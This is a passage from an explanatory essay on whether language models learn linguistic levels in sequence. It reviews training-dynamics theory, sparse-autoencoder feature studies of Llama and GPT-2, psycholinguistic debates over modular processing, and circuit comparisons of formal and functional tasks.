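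Both stages in this experiment belong to syntax, so they can't show that one linguistic level supports the next. But the experiment does hint at how syntax interacts with other kinds of learning. When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention, the prediction error fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. They attribute this to another strategy, perhaps one that treats the text more like an unordered collection of words, and found that it competed with syntactic attention. If they suppressed syntactic attention for too long, it never showed its usual sudden increase. If each level prepared a model for the next, learning about words should help it learn syntax, but here too much of the other strategy interfered.

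Other models also acquire grammar quickly. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals, such as "mice", before agreement across an intervening clause. A linguist would put both at the same level and explain them with the same agreement rule.

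### The comparison with children

Infants learn to sort the sounds of their language during the first year, and later build a vocabulary and put words together. Orhan and colleagues see a broad resemblance to their speech model, but the model needed much more data. A child hears about 10 million words in the first year, while the model's vowel geometry emerged only after about a billion, including many repetitions of the same recordings. Across models and levels, they estimate that networks need 100 to 10,000 times as much data as children.

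Some of this gap may come from what children learn outside language. Orhan and colleagues cite a study in which speech models learned phonemes from less data after training on ambient sounds. But even if the amounts of data were equal, a shared order would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Any learner that starts from raw sound, whatever its method, has to find some regularities in short stretches before it can use relations between words.

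The resemblance also weakens on closer inspection. Bunzeck and Zarrieß describe an earlier study by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen in which BERT and GPT-2 learned frequent function words, such as "the" and "of", early. Children's first words, by contrast, are mostly nouns and verbs. The models' order follows word frequency. Children also hear "the" more often than "ball", but they can see the ball and want it.

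### Learning the strongest patterns first

A network might follow the same sequence simply because it learns strong patterns before weak ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed this mathematically in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Suppose such a network must learn that canaries and salmon move, that oaks and roses have roots, and that each of the four has one property of its own, such as flying or petals. The distinction between animals and plants affects all four items, while the distinction between canary and salmon affects only two. The singular value $s$, the standard measure of a pattern's strength, is 1.73 for the first distinction and 1 for the second.

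The time a deep linear network with one hidden layer needs to learn a pattern is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s} \ln \frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the speed of learning, and $\varepsilon$ is both the pattern's small initial strength in the network and the error that remains at time $t$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the network needs 3.0 units of time to separate animals from plants, and 4.6 to separate the canary from the salmon. In a network without a hidden layer, the time is $\tau \ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which gives 5.2 and 4.6, so the advantage of the stronger pattern disappears.

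The deep network makes almost no progress on each pattern for a long time, then learns it quickly. A network can therefore show such stages without discovering a rule, so the jumps in BERT and Pythia are not by themselves evidence that those models discovered one.

Orhan and colleagues did not find the predicted order among nouns, in which larger WordNet categories emerge before smaller ones. For example, carnivores did not separate from rodents and primates before dogs separated from cats. This is a poor test of the theory, because they measured the timing in the speech model, whose noun scores mostly reflect sound. The size of a WordNet category also doesn't measure the strength of a pattern in the training data. A text model would be a better test, since Nava and Wyart found that broad divisions between nouns account for more of the variation in word co-occurrence than narrow ones.

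Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, offer an explanation that is closer to sentences. They generated strings from artificial grammars in which every symbol expands into a short sequence of symbols one level down, in one of $m$ ways, until only tokens are left. Tokens that share a parent are strongly correlated. For each further level that one has to climb to reach a common ancestor, the correlation is weaker by a factor of $m$. A network has to distinguish these correlations from chance, and the chance fluctuations in $P$ examples shrink only with $\sqrt{P}$. Each deeper level therefore takes $m^2$ times as much data:

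$$P_\ell \propto v\, m^{2\ell - 1}$$

Here $\ell$ is the level, counted up from the tokens, and $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level. With $m = 8$, as in one of their experiments, the second level needs 64 times as much data as the first, and the third needs 4,096 times as much. Transformers trained on these strings improved in steps, at close to the predicted amounts of data. Cagnetta and Wyart also used the correlations between tokens in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia to predict when models would stop benefiting from more data. As predicted, models that could see only a short stretch of text stopped benefiting at smaller amounts of data than models that could see a longer one.

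The symbols in these grammars are arbitrary and every level works in the same way, so nothing distinguishes phonology, syntax and semantics. The network still learns the levels in order, at intervals of a constant factor. With $m = 3$ the factor would be 9, close to the tenfold intervals in the speech model, but nobody has shown that real speech has this structure. If range alone determined the order, networks would learn sounds before words and words before syntax. They would also learn agreement with a nearby subject before agreement across a clause, which can't be predicted from the list of linguistic levels.

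The linguistic description could still be useful if one level depended on another. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose suppressing a speech model's representation of word forms during training to see whether syntax then fails to develop. To test the order itself, researchers could invent a language in which a restriction on meaning is exactly as widespread, frequent and short-range as an agreement rule. Choosing neighbouring words of equal frequency would not be enough, because the grammatical pattern would still be stronger. "These dogs" follows a rule that covers thousands of nouns, while "the dogs barked" reflects a fact about dogs. If the strength and range of a pattern determined when it was learned, networks would learn both restrictions in the invented language at the same time. If they consistently learned the agreement rule first, the difference between syntax and semantics would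 explain something that neither strength nor range does.

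## Sorting a network's learned features by linguistic level

Researchers can use SAEs to sort individual learned features by linguistic level, instead of probing whole activations, and check whether the levels appear one after another across the layers. One research group has tried this twice on the same model and got different results.

### Eighteen phenomena from a textbook

In February 2025, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for 18 phenomena from a linguistics textbook. They had an SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, with more than 250,000 learned features per layer. For each phenomenon they presented one "representative" feature. Its layer is in brackets:

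| Level | Phenomena |
|---|---|
| Phonetics | Sibilants such as [s] (7), vowels (7) |
| Phonology | Stress (9) |
| Morphology | Past tense (8), -er as in "baker" (12), plural nouns (12) |
| Syntax | Intransitive verbs (17), transitive verbs (17), linking verbs (18), genitive (20), inversion (21) |
| Semantics | Causality (22), contrast (24), sequence (25), metaphor (26), simile (26) |
| Pragmatics | Discourse markers (27), politeness (31) |

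The layers match the textbook's order almost perfectly. In 127 of the 128 pairs of phenomena from different levels, the phenomenon from the later level has the higher layer. The exception is the past tense, which is one layer below stress. The order in BERT was far less regular.

To find candidates, Jing and colleagues ran sentences containing a phenomenon through the model and ranked the learned features by how many of the sentences activated them. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers kept only those nearly inactive on control sentences. The controls for "I like these books" included "I like these book", which only drops the plural ending, and the grammatical "I like this book".

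This procedure can leave several candidates in different layers, and it doesn't determine which one should represent the phenomenon. Suppose the past tense and politeness each had a good feature at layers 5, 15 and 25. Of the nine ways to choose one feature for each, three would put the past tense in an earlier layer than politeness, three would put politeness earlier, and three would put both in the same layer. The same kind of choice arises in the real model. The team represented politeness with a feature from layer 31, but used four politeness features from layer 26 in another experiment.

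The paper prints no examples of its test sentences, which is a particular problem for the sound levels. The vowel feature scored perfectly, meaning it was active on every test sentence and, once the researchers had excluded weak activations, on none of the controls. But every English sentence contains vowels, so ordinary sentences can't have served as vowel-free controls. Jing and colleagues remark that the model knows the International Phonetic Alphabet accurately, so the test sentences may have contained phonetic transcriptions. If so, the feature may detect a kind of notation, as another feature might detect Cyrillic letters. McLaughlin and colleagues' work on rhyme is better evidence that a text model represents sounds, because their probe had to find the phonemes of normally spelled words.

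### Necessity, sufficiency and telltale words

Jing and colleagues scored each candidate with two probabilities:

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(\text{active with the phenomenon} \mid \text{inactive without it})$$

$$\text{necessity} = P(\text{inactive without the phenomenon} \mid \text{active with it})$$

Suppose that, out of 50 pairs of sentences, a feature is active only on the sentence with the phenomenon in 36 pairs, on both sentences in 4 and on neither in 10. Its sufficiency is $36/(36+10) = 0.78$, and its necessity is $36/(36+4) = 0.90$. The researchers combine the two with the harmonic mean, here 0.84, which is low if either number is low.

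These terms usually describe causes, and here the phenomenon is the cause and the feature's activity is the effect. A high score therefore doesn't show that the feature makes the model produce the phenomenon. It also doesn't show whether the feature detects the phenomenon or a word that usually comes with it. One test sentence for similes was "Her eyes shine like stars", with "Her eyes shine" as a control. A feature that detected the word "like" would score well on such pairs without representing comparison. Metaphor has no such marker word, and it had the lowest score of the 18 phenomena (81.6 out of 100).

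In another test, the past-tense feature was active on all 80 sentences with a past tense and on none of the 320 with the suffixes -er, -ing, -less or -ness, so it is not a feature for suffixes in general. A feature for the letters "ed" would give the same result, so the researchers would also have to test words like "went", a past tense without "ed", and "bed", which contains "ed" but is not a past tense.

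### Four stages instead of six levels

*LinguaLens*, the version that Jing and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2025, is much larger. It covers 145 phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 sentence pairs for each. It leaves out phonetics and phonology.

The selection is also more systematic. For each phenomenon, Jing and colleagues ranked the features in a layer by the combined score and gave the top ten to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each matched. The prompt named the phenomenon, and one of its worked examples gives "Marks passive voice constructions" as the right interpretation of a feature that is active on "The" and "cat". Such a prompt could bias GPT-4o toward the answer the researchers expected. Three linguists nevertheless agreed with GPT-4o on 279 of 290 sampled candidates. GPT-4o had accepted only 130 of the sampled candidates, so many highly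 ranked features were rejected.

To see what each layer does, the team ran 50 English sentences through the model and listed the phenomena whose features were active most often and most strongly. They then grouped the layers into four stages:

| Layers | Stage | Some of the leading phenomena |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax | Past tense, plural, passive voice |
| 3–8 | Complex syntax and early pragmatics | Relative clauses, inversion, metaphor |
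| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | Tag questions, turn-taking, politeness |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric | Metaphor, personification, politeness |

Pragmatics now comes before deep semantics, which reverses the textbook's order and that of the February version. Individual phenomena have moved as well, even though the model is the same:

| Phenomenon | Layer in February | Layers in LinguaLens |
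|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 8 | 0–2 |
| Plural nouns | 12 | 0–2 |
| Linking verbs | 18 | 0–2 |
| Genitive | 20 | 0–2 |
| Inversion | 21 | 3–8 |
| Metaphor | 26 | 3–8 and 17–31 |
| Discourse markers | 27 | 9–16 |
| Politeness | 31 | 9–16 and 17–31 |

The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because a phenomenon can have features in many layers. But if it does, no single layer can represent it, and the neat progression from layer 7 to layer 31 came largely from the choice of representatives.

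The new order depends partly on the names of the stages. LinguaLens itself classifies at least four of the ten leading phenomena in the "deep semantics" stage as pragmatics alone: politeness, asserting something, expressing a feeling and telling someone to do something. It labels metaphor as both semantic and pragmatic. Dozens of other phenomena also have two labels, and some phenomena overlap. For example, "She walked home" could illustrate either "past tense", which is labelled as morphology and semantics, or a separate entry for reference to past time, which is labelled as semantics only.

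Jing and colleagues also report how strongly the selected features were active at various depths. At layer 0, which belongs to the morphology stage, the average maximum activation for English was 0.03 for morphological features and 0.13 for pragmatic ones. By layer 30, the averages for all four levels had risen to between 1.9 and 2.6. These averages don't show one level replacing another as depth increases, but they aren't enough to confirm or reject the stages, which also depend on how often features are active.

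The level labels are more useful for comparing languages. For 24 phenomena found in both Chinese and English, the team counted how many of the English features were also among the Chinese ones. The overlap was greater for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. A linguist would expect this, since languages differ more in how they mark the past tense than in what a promise is. However, only two of the 24 phenomena were morphological. The overlap was also greater in the first 16 layers than in the last 16, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the upper layers specialised in deep semantics and semantic features were the ones that languages shared.

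### Turning features up and down

To test whether a feature affects the model's output, Jing and colleagues set its value to 10 (enhancement) or 0 (ablation) while the model generated text. They then used GPT-4o to compare the result with the model's usual output. An enhancement succeeded if the phenomenon became more prominent, and an ablation succeeded if it became less prominent. The researchers made the same changes to random features from the same layer. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

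| Phenomenon | Enhanced: chosen feature | Enhanced: random | Ablated: chosen feature | Ablated: random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verbs | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 46.9 |

The score combines two effects. If $T$ is the success rate for the chosen feature and $R$ the rate for random ones, they are

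$$E_{\text{enhance}} = \frac{T - R}{1 - R}, \qquad E_{\text{ablate}} = \frac{T - R}{T}$$

and the score is their harmonic mean, times 100. For the past tense, the effects are $(0.12 - 0.04)/0.96 = 0.083$ and $(0.48 - 0.44)/0.48 = 0.083$, so the score is 8.3. For politeness they are $(0.60 - 0.32)/0.68 = 0.412$ and $(0.44 - 0.20)/0.44 = 0.545$, which gives 46.9.

With 50 trials, the past-tense feature succeeded six times when enhanced and the random features twice. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The corresponding numbers for politeness are 30 and 16, which is much harder to attribute to chance. (LinguaLens reprints the table from February but describes the results as averages over three features.)

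Ablating the simile feature worked slightly less well than ablating random ones, so its effect is negative, at $(0.48 - 0.52)/0.48 = -0.083$. In such cases, Jing and colleagues drop the minus sign and halve the number. This rule gives a simile score of 7.6, close to the 6.9 in the table. Strangely, it also gives higher scores to worse failures. The score would be 0 if ablation had no effect, but 31 if the success rates were 40% for the simile feature and 60% for random ones.

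The scores also can't show that a model controls politeness more directly than tense, because setting a feature to 10 is a much bigger change in a low layer. The English morphological features had an average maximum of only 0.35 at layer 8, where the past-tense feature is, so 10 is almost 30 times as high. The pragmatic features reached about 2 at layer 30, next to the politeness feature, so 10 is only about five times as high. The outputs fit this explanation. The model asked, "Can I please have your email address?" when politeness was enhanced, but produced fragments such as "I having me had" when the past tense was enhanced. Jing and colleagues say past-tense forms became far more frequent in such text. GPT-4o also judged accuracy and fit with the context, so the low success rate may understate the effect on verb forms.

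The team used GPT-4o as the judge because people could not easily see the effect of changing a single feature. Changing several at once didn't help much. In layer 26, Jing and colleagues changed up to four features for simile or politeness together, running 200 trials for each kind of change. As they changed more features, enhancement succeeded less often and ablation more often. But the same happened with random features, probably because every additional change damaged the text.

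### Do models have features for grammatical errors?

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) set a stricter test by looking for features that both detect grammatical violations and lower the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They used sentence pairs from BLiMP, which cover 13 phenomena, from agreement to the use of words like "ever". They tested six models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, with SAEs at four depths in each.

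For each feature, they computed how much more active it was on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. They set the highest-scoring features to zero, did the same with an equal number of random features, and measured the change in the logarithm of each sentence's probability. To count as a set of error detectors, the chosen features had to meet three conditions in the same layer:

1. Ablating them makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than ablating random features.
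2. It leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
3. It affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Testing six models on 13 phenomena gave 78 cases. In 59 of them, ablation made ungrammatical sentences significantly more probable, so a study that tested only this effect would have reported success. All three conditions held with statistical significance in only one case, which involved GPT-2. Hardy and Padó also found no features common to all the phenomena.

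The usual obstacle was that ablation also changed the probability of grammatical sentences. In GPT-2, for example, it raised the log-probability of ungrammatical questions and relative clauses by 0.59, but also raised that of the grammatical versions by 0.20. The features seem to influence sentence probability more generally. Using only the best feature did not solve the problem.

To test whether ablation changes ungrammatical sentences more, Hardy and Padó compare the two sentences' log-probabilities after ablation, not the changes in them. This makes the test stricter than it sounds, because the result also depends on which sentence the model gave a higher probability beforehand. With determiners and nouns, as in "these books", ablation raised the log-probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of the grammatical ones by only 0.05. This case failed because GPT-2 still gave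 the grammatical versions higher log-probabilities on average. Comparing the changes directly might have let a few more cases pass this condition, but ablation would still have affected the grammatical sentences.

The result doesn't mean that the models lack grammar, since they gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 74% to 80% of pairs. A model can do this without an error detector. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so anything that raises the probability of "bark" after "the dogs" leaves less for "barks". Hardy and Padó also suggest that the SAEs may have merged error detectors with other features, or that the models may spread the information over several layers.

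Their conditions would improve the experiments on politeness too. Jing and colleagues measured whether ablation made a text less polite, but not whether it changed the text in other ways. A feature that made the model generally more talkative might well raise the number of polite phrases.

### Stretching the names of the levels

Other researchers have used linguistic levels to interpret descriptions of features after the fact. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) identifies 540 features, out of about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, that are active mainly in one of 15 languages. GPT-4.1 described each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most. Andrylie and colleagues see "hierarchical processing" in these descriptions, in which early layers deal with morphemes, function words and punctuation,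 middle layers with phrases and clauses, and deep layers with discourse and conversation.

They did not fix the levels beforehand or count how many features belonged to each. They also say that many concepts from earlier layers remain in later ones, and that they concentrated on what is distinctive about the deeper layers. Reading the descriptions this way makes them likely to find a progression. A model with morphological features in every layer and a few discourse features near the top would seem to move from morphology to discourse, even if most features in its top layers were still morphological.

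Some of the descriptions could fit more than one level. In the last layer, 15, a feature that Andrylie and colleagues associate with formal writing responds to numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and names, several of which they consider typical of the early layers. The progression also has exceptions. A Thai feature for the word "Thailand" appears as early as layer 5, and the descriptions for Russian still emphasise morphology in layers 13 to 15. In tests, the descriptions predicted a feature's activity with about 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, which supports the descriptions but not their assignment to levels.

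Much of the pattern could be described without linguistic terms, by saying that features in later layers respond to longer stretches of text. When the researchers followed an English sentence through the model, features in layers 0 to 2 responded to words such as "has" and "the", those in layers 4 to 8 responded to phrases, and those in layer 15 responded to almost the whole sentence.

People sometimes also use "syntax" for any difference in form. The small model GPT-2 has mostly different specialised features for sums in symbols, such as "2 + 2", and sums in words, such as "two plus two". Both expressions consist of a number, an operator and another number, in the same order, but they differ in notation and the model receives different tokens for them. The difference in features therefore doesn't show that the features respond to syntax rather than meaning.

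"Eight minus three" and "three less than eight" differ in syntax, since they put the numbers in opposite orders. In GPT-2, sums worded in these two ways share their most specialised feature, while sums written in symbols have a different one. The features therefore follow the notation, even though "eight minus three" is closer in syntax to "8 − 3" than to "three less than eight".

The term "semantics" can be used just as loosely. GPT-2's overall pattern of activity is more similar for two texts on the same topic than for two texts on different topics, but texts on the same topic can differ in meaning. For example, "8 − 3" and "5 × 3" are both arithmetic but have different values. A model could group all arithmetic together without representing what any particular expression means.

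### What a fair test would require

LinguaLens has many of the materials for a better test, including a large set of phenomena and paired sentences. Linguists who had not seen the activations would first assign each phenomenon to a level. Phenomena with two labels could form separate groups, so nobody could decide afterwards whether metaphor counts as semantics or pragmatics.

Researchers would then report every feature, in every layer, that passes a fixed threshold on new sentences. With the full list, they could randomly assign the phenomena to groups of the same sizes as the real levels and see how often these groups line up with the layers as well as the real levels do. This would not be a fair check on the 18 representatives, because their order could result from choosing features with the levels in mind. It holds in 127 of 128 pairs, which is far too regular to be due to chance, but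 the shuffling test can't rule out that kind of selection.

The levels would also have to be compared with groupings unrelated to linguistics, such as how common a phenomenon is, how many tokens it spans, or whether a single word reveals it. Simile and metaphor would be a useful pair to test, because both belong to semantics but only similes usually contain a word like "like" or "as". If the layers follow the levels, features for simile should be in about the same layers as features for metaphor. If telltale words matter more, features for simile should be closer to features for the past tense, which a single word can also reveal.

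## Does language itself divide into levels?

Every test of the order claim compares a network with a list of levels that runs from sound to use. Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people process language in that order. If people don't, a network that doesn't follow the order could still be handling language as people do.

### Description and processing

Linguistic levels can be understood as different descriptions of the same sentence, much as an architect may draw separate plans of a house for the rooms, the wiring and the pipes. The plans don't show whether the wiring or the pipes go in first. Likewise, in "The dogs barked", the [z], the plural, the subject and the assertion about dogs are all present together, and a linguist can describe any of them first.

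A theory of processing goes further, because it concerns what happens in a listener's head, or in a program, and when. It may assign sound, structure and meaning to separate mechanisms. It may also have these mechanisms work one after another, each starting from the finished result of the one before. The first idea doesn't imply the second, since separate mechanisms could work at the same time and exchange partial results. The order claim about layers needs something like the sequence, so the fact that linguists can describe language at several levels doesn't support it.

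### Where the pipeline came from

Tenney and colleagues compared BERT with the "classical pipeline" of language software, but Niu and colleagues call it naive to think the field ever had one. They say the pioneers of machine translation in the 1950s were careful to pass as much ambiguity as possible from each stage to the next.

Their source, Sparck Jones (2000), in *R.H. Richens*, gives a slightly different account. Richens, a botanist who worked on translation in his spare time, thought that machines needed separate stages because of their practical limits, whereas people could use several kinds of information at once. He thought each stage should resolve as much as it could, though much would inevitably be left for later. Richens (1959), in *Tigris and Euphrates*, also describes a tendency to settle the use of a word as early in the program as possible, because one solution is often needed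 for the next. According to Sparck Jones, Richens did let some ambiguity through into the translation. Still, the pioneers seem to have left ambiguity unresolved more from necessity than from principle.

Richens's examples show why a fixed order was awkward. The Japanese particle "ni" can mean "in", or it can mark who performs the action of a passive verb, like the English "by". In one sentence, zigzag configurations are found "ni" the chromosomes, which could grammatically mean either in them or by them. A translator chooses "in", knowing that chromosomes don't make observations, so the meaning settles the syntax. Poetry can require the reverse. The poet Richard Crashaw wrote of "silken flatteries" that swell a few "fond hours" into a false eternity. A program that rejected odd combinations of meaning would get stuck on such lines and do better to rely on their syntax. Other researchers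 in Cambridge, including Margaret Masterman, were already running semantic analysis alongside syntactic analysis.

The strict sequence became popular only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Niu and colleagues attribute this partly to programmers who relied too much on classical logic, and partly to psychologists who thought the mind consisted of modules. The best-known book on modules is Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor considered language and low-level perception "informationally encapsulated", meaning that they can't draw on the systems that form beliefs and make decisions. If so, a listener could not use knowledge of chromosomes to guide the first analysis of "ni", only to reject the result afterwards. In the *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), Fodor contrasted this view with interactionism,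 which stresses the continuity between perception and thought. The boundary Fodor drew between language and general thought doesn't imply that syntax and semantics are separate modules within language, or that one runs before the other.

Niu and colleagues say that theorists began to apologise for the pipeline almost immediately. In 1989, Willem Levelt called processing "incremental", meaning that a later step can start on the beginning of a sentence while an earlier step is still working on the rest. William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler had called it "highly flexible" and "even opportunistic" in 1987, but their chapter is titled "Against Modularity", so they were opposing the pipeline rather than apologising for it.

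Levelt's book is about speaking, which goes from an intention to sounds. This complicates the comparison with a model like GPT-2, which reads a text and then produces a word. Its top layers would hold meaning if it worked like a listener, but word forms if it worked like a speaker.

### The case against separate levels

Construction grammar, a theory closely associated with the linguist Adele Goldberg, rejects a sharp boundary between words and syntax. It treats words, idioms and sentence patterns as constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a meaning or use. They differ in how much they leave open:

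| Construction | What can vary |
|---|---|
| "dog" | Only the ending |
| "kick the bucket" | The form of the verb |
| "drive someone crazy" | The person, and the adjective within limits ("insane" or "bananas", but not "sad") |
| "give someone something" | Nearly every word |

A dictionary would list the first and a grammar book would explain the last, but there is no obvious line between them. The Polish linguist Witold Mańczak reached a similar conclusion from word frequencies. According to Borchmann's *Language Models Model Language* (2025), Mańczak thought that grammar merely covers frequent patterns shared by large classes of words, and that rules and exceptions differ only in frequency. Borchmann regards the success of language models as a large-scale validation of this idea. That success is weak support, because a model trained to predict text has to match the frequencies in the text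 even if a system of rules produced them.

Goldberg also co-wrote the broadest recent argument against separate levels, *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, *Neuron*, 2026). One of its examples is the choice between "gave a book to her" and "gave her a book". The second pattern works less well with longer, more formal verbs, so "returned her the book" sounds odd. Long phrases tend to go last. Speakers also tend to avoid the second pattern when the recipient is not a living being, as when someone gives a book to a library. The topic of the conversation affects the choice too.

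Nastase and colleagues conclude that no single level predicts what people say. This is compatible with a theory that has separate levels, because several levels can influence one choice, and the list of influences is sorted by level. But the example counts against a pipeline that completes the syntactic choice before meaning or topic can affect it.

Timing experiments give more direct evidence that people combine levels. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite four studies from the 1990s. In one, people read sentences that began "The defendant examined by the lawyer" or "The evidence examined by the lawyer". Readers tend to assume at first that the defendant is examining something, and slow down when they reach "by the lawyer". They had much less trouble with the second sentence, because evidence can't examine anything. In another study, researchers tracked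 people's eyes as they followed instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". With only one apple in view, people often looked at an empty towel, as if the apple should go there. With two apples, one of them on a towel, they rarely did, because "on the towel" now identified which apple to move.

Word meaning and the visible scene thus affected the syntactic analysis very quickly. Defenders of modules can reply that syntax still comes first and that a later step rejects bad analyses. But the faster that step happens, the less the two theories' predictions differ.

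Resnik, a commentator, argued that language, unlike object recognition, "decomposes into very distinct subproblems", and that this is one reason to doubt that networks and people would solve it in the same way. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this division "has been overemphasized in psycholinguistics". But they don't want to discard linguistic theory. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern can be real because it helps to explain and predict, even if it matches no single mechanism. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so nothing in their heads may correspond to just this belief. Similarly, a linguistic level could be a good description of what a speaker or a network does even if no brain region or layer is devoted to it.

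Nastase and colleagues argue that in a language model, morphology, syntax and semantics are all geometric relations between points in one space, and that the boundaries people draw between them "are our own". They cite brain research as support. Shain and colleagues found that phrase length affected activity throughout the brain's language areas, and that the same areas responded to meaning. Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity during about 100 hours of conversation and predicted it far better from the activations of Whisper, a speech recognition model, than from phoneme and part-of-speech labels. Many electrodes responded both to speech sounds and to the wider context.

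This is better evidence against separate brain regions than against separate levels. An activation contains much more detail than a phoneme label, so it could predict more even if the brain also used phonemes. Superposition, where distinct learned features share neurons, would also be expected to produce mixed responses. A single space can still hold separable kinds of information. When Acevedo and colleagues removed syntax vectors from the activations of DeepSeek-V3, paraphrases became slightly easier to find.

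The Whisper results also retain some order, which Nastase and colleagues call a "soft hierarchy". Acoustic activations from an early layer predicted activity mainly in sensory and motor areas, while contextual word activations were most predictive in higher-level language areas. Their better evidence for fusion comes from language models, where parts of the attention mechanism that seem to link verbs to their objects are also sensitive to whether the link is plausible.

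They conclude that explaining language will require new theories, not the "incremental refinement of algebraic-symbolic theories", in which rules combine symbols much as algebra does. They propose two principles instead of such rules: a shared space with many dimensions, and learning from context. These principles also fit many abilities other than language, so they don't predict which sentences English allows. Futrell and Mahowald point out that linguists' theories are still the best available for that.

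### Keeping the levels without the sequence

Some regularities depend on one kind of information and ignore the rest. The choice between [z] and [s] in English plurals doesn't depend on what the words mean, and verb endings follow the same pattern, as in "digs" and "kicks". Agreement can ignore meaning as well. "Scissors" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one tool, and "furniture" takes a singular verb even when it refers to a roomful of objects.

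Sound and syntax can group the same words differently. In "This is the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese", speakers tend to pause before each "that", which divides the sentence into three consecutive parts. In the syntax, each "that" clause forms a phrase with the noun before it, so the second clause is nested inside the first. A single structure could not easily represent both groupings.

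Brain damage can also affect some abilities more than others. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, leave out word endings and small words. They may misunderstand "The boy was pushed by the girl" but not "The ball was pushed by the girl", where only one reading makes sense. People with semantic dementia gradually lose the meanings of words, while their sentences remain largely grammatical. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that highly selective deficits seem to conflict with their view, and suggest that models with sparser activity and a spatial layout might explain them. But the deficits don't match the levels neatly. Many people who leave out endings can still judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so they may still know syntax but be unable to use that knowledge quickly.

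The linguist Ray Jackendoff proposed a way to keep the levels without a fixed order. In Noam Chomsky's grammars, only syntax builds structures freely, and other rules derive sound and meaning from them. In Jackendoff's parallel architecture, set out in 2002, phonology, syntax and semantics each have their own units and rules of combination, and other rules link them. Words are among these linking rules, so "dog" connects a sequence of sounds, the category noun and a kind of animal. "Kick the bucket" has the ordinary syntax of a verb and its object, but the whole phrase is linked to the meaning "die". Jackendoff can therefore treat idioms much as construction grammarians do and still recognise syntax as a level.

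A listener starts from sound and a speaker starts from meaning, but both use the same links between levels. Partial results at one level can narrow the options at another, so meaning can settle the syntax of "ni".

A network organised like this would have separable kinds of information but no particular order of layers. That would fit Niu and colleagues' suggestion of parallel stripes running through BERT. Researchers could test this by damaging the syntactic information in a network and checking whether relations between word meanings survive. If the levels are thoroughly fused, the damage should spread to those relations too.

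### Formal and functional ability

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew a different boundary, between formal and functional ability. Formal ability is what a speaker needs to get the form of language right, including phonology, morphology, syntax and the meanings of words. Functional ability is what a speaker needs to use language in the world, such as reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. This boundary divides semantics, since knowing that roses are flowers counts as formal ability while knowing that Paris is the capital of France counts as functional.

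The proposal draws on research into a "language network" in the brain. This network responds to both syntax and word meaning, and has no separate region for each. It does not respond to arithmetic, music or computer code. Some neuroscientists dispute this account. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might do better at functional tasks if they separated formal and functional abilities as the brain does.

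In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters already use separate mechanisms for formal and functional tasks. The five formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing between "he" and "she", choosing between "ever" and "never", completing phrases like "Roses are a type of", and forming plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks were working out who receives an object, remembering which box contains what, recalling the colours of objects, choosing an end date for a war that is later than its start, and naming capitals.

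For each task, they estimated how much every connection between the model's components affected the answer. They then looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. To test a circuit for agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet", but replaced everything that passed through connections outside the circuit with values from "The key on the cabinet". The circuit's score is

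$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

where $m$ is the performance of the intact model, $m_0$ its performance on the altered sentence, and $m_C$ its performance when only the circuit receives the original values. Suppose the model's preference for plural over singular verbs is 0.8 for "keys", −0.8 for "key" and 0.56 with the circuit alone. Then $F = (0.56 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85$.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of $20/180 = 0.11$. The second was transfer, the score $F$ of one task's circuit on another task. The table gives the medians.

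| Tasks compared | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

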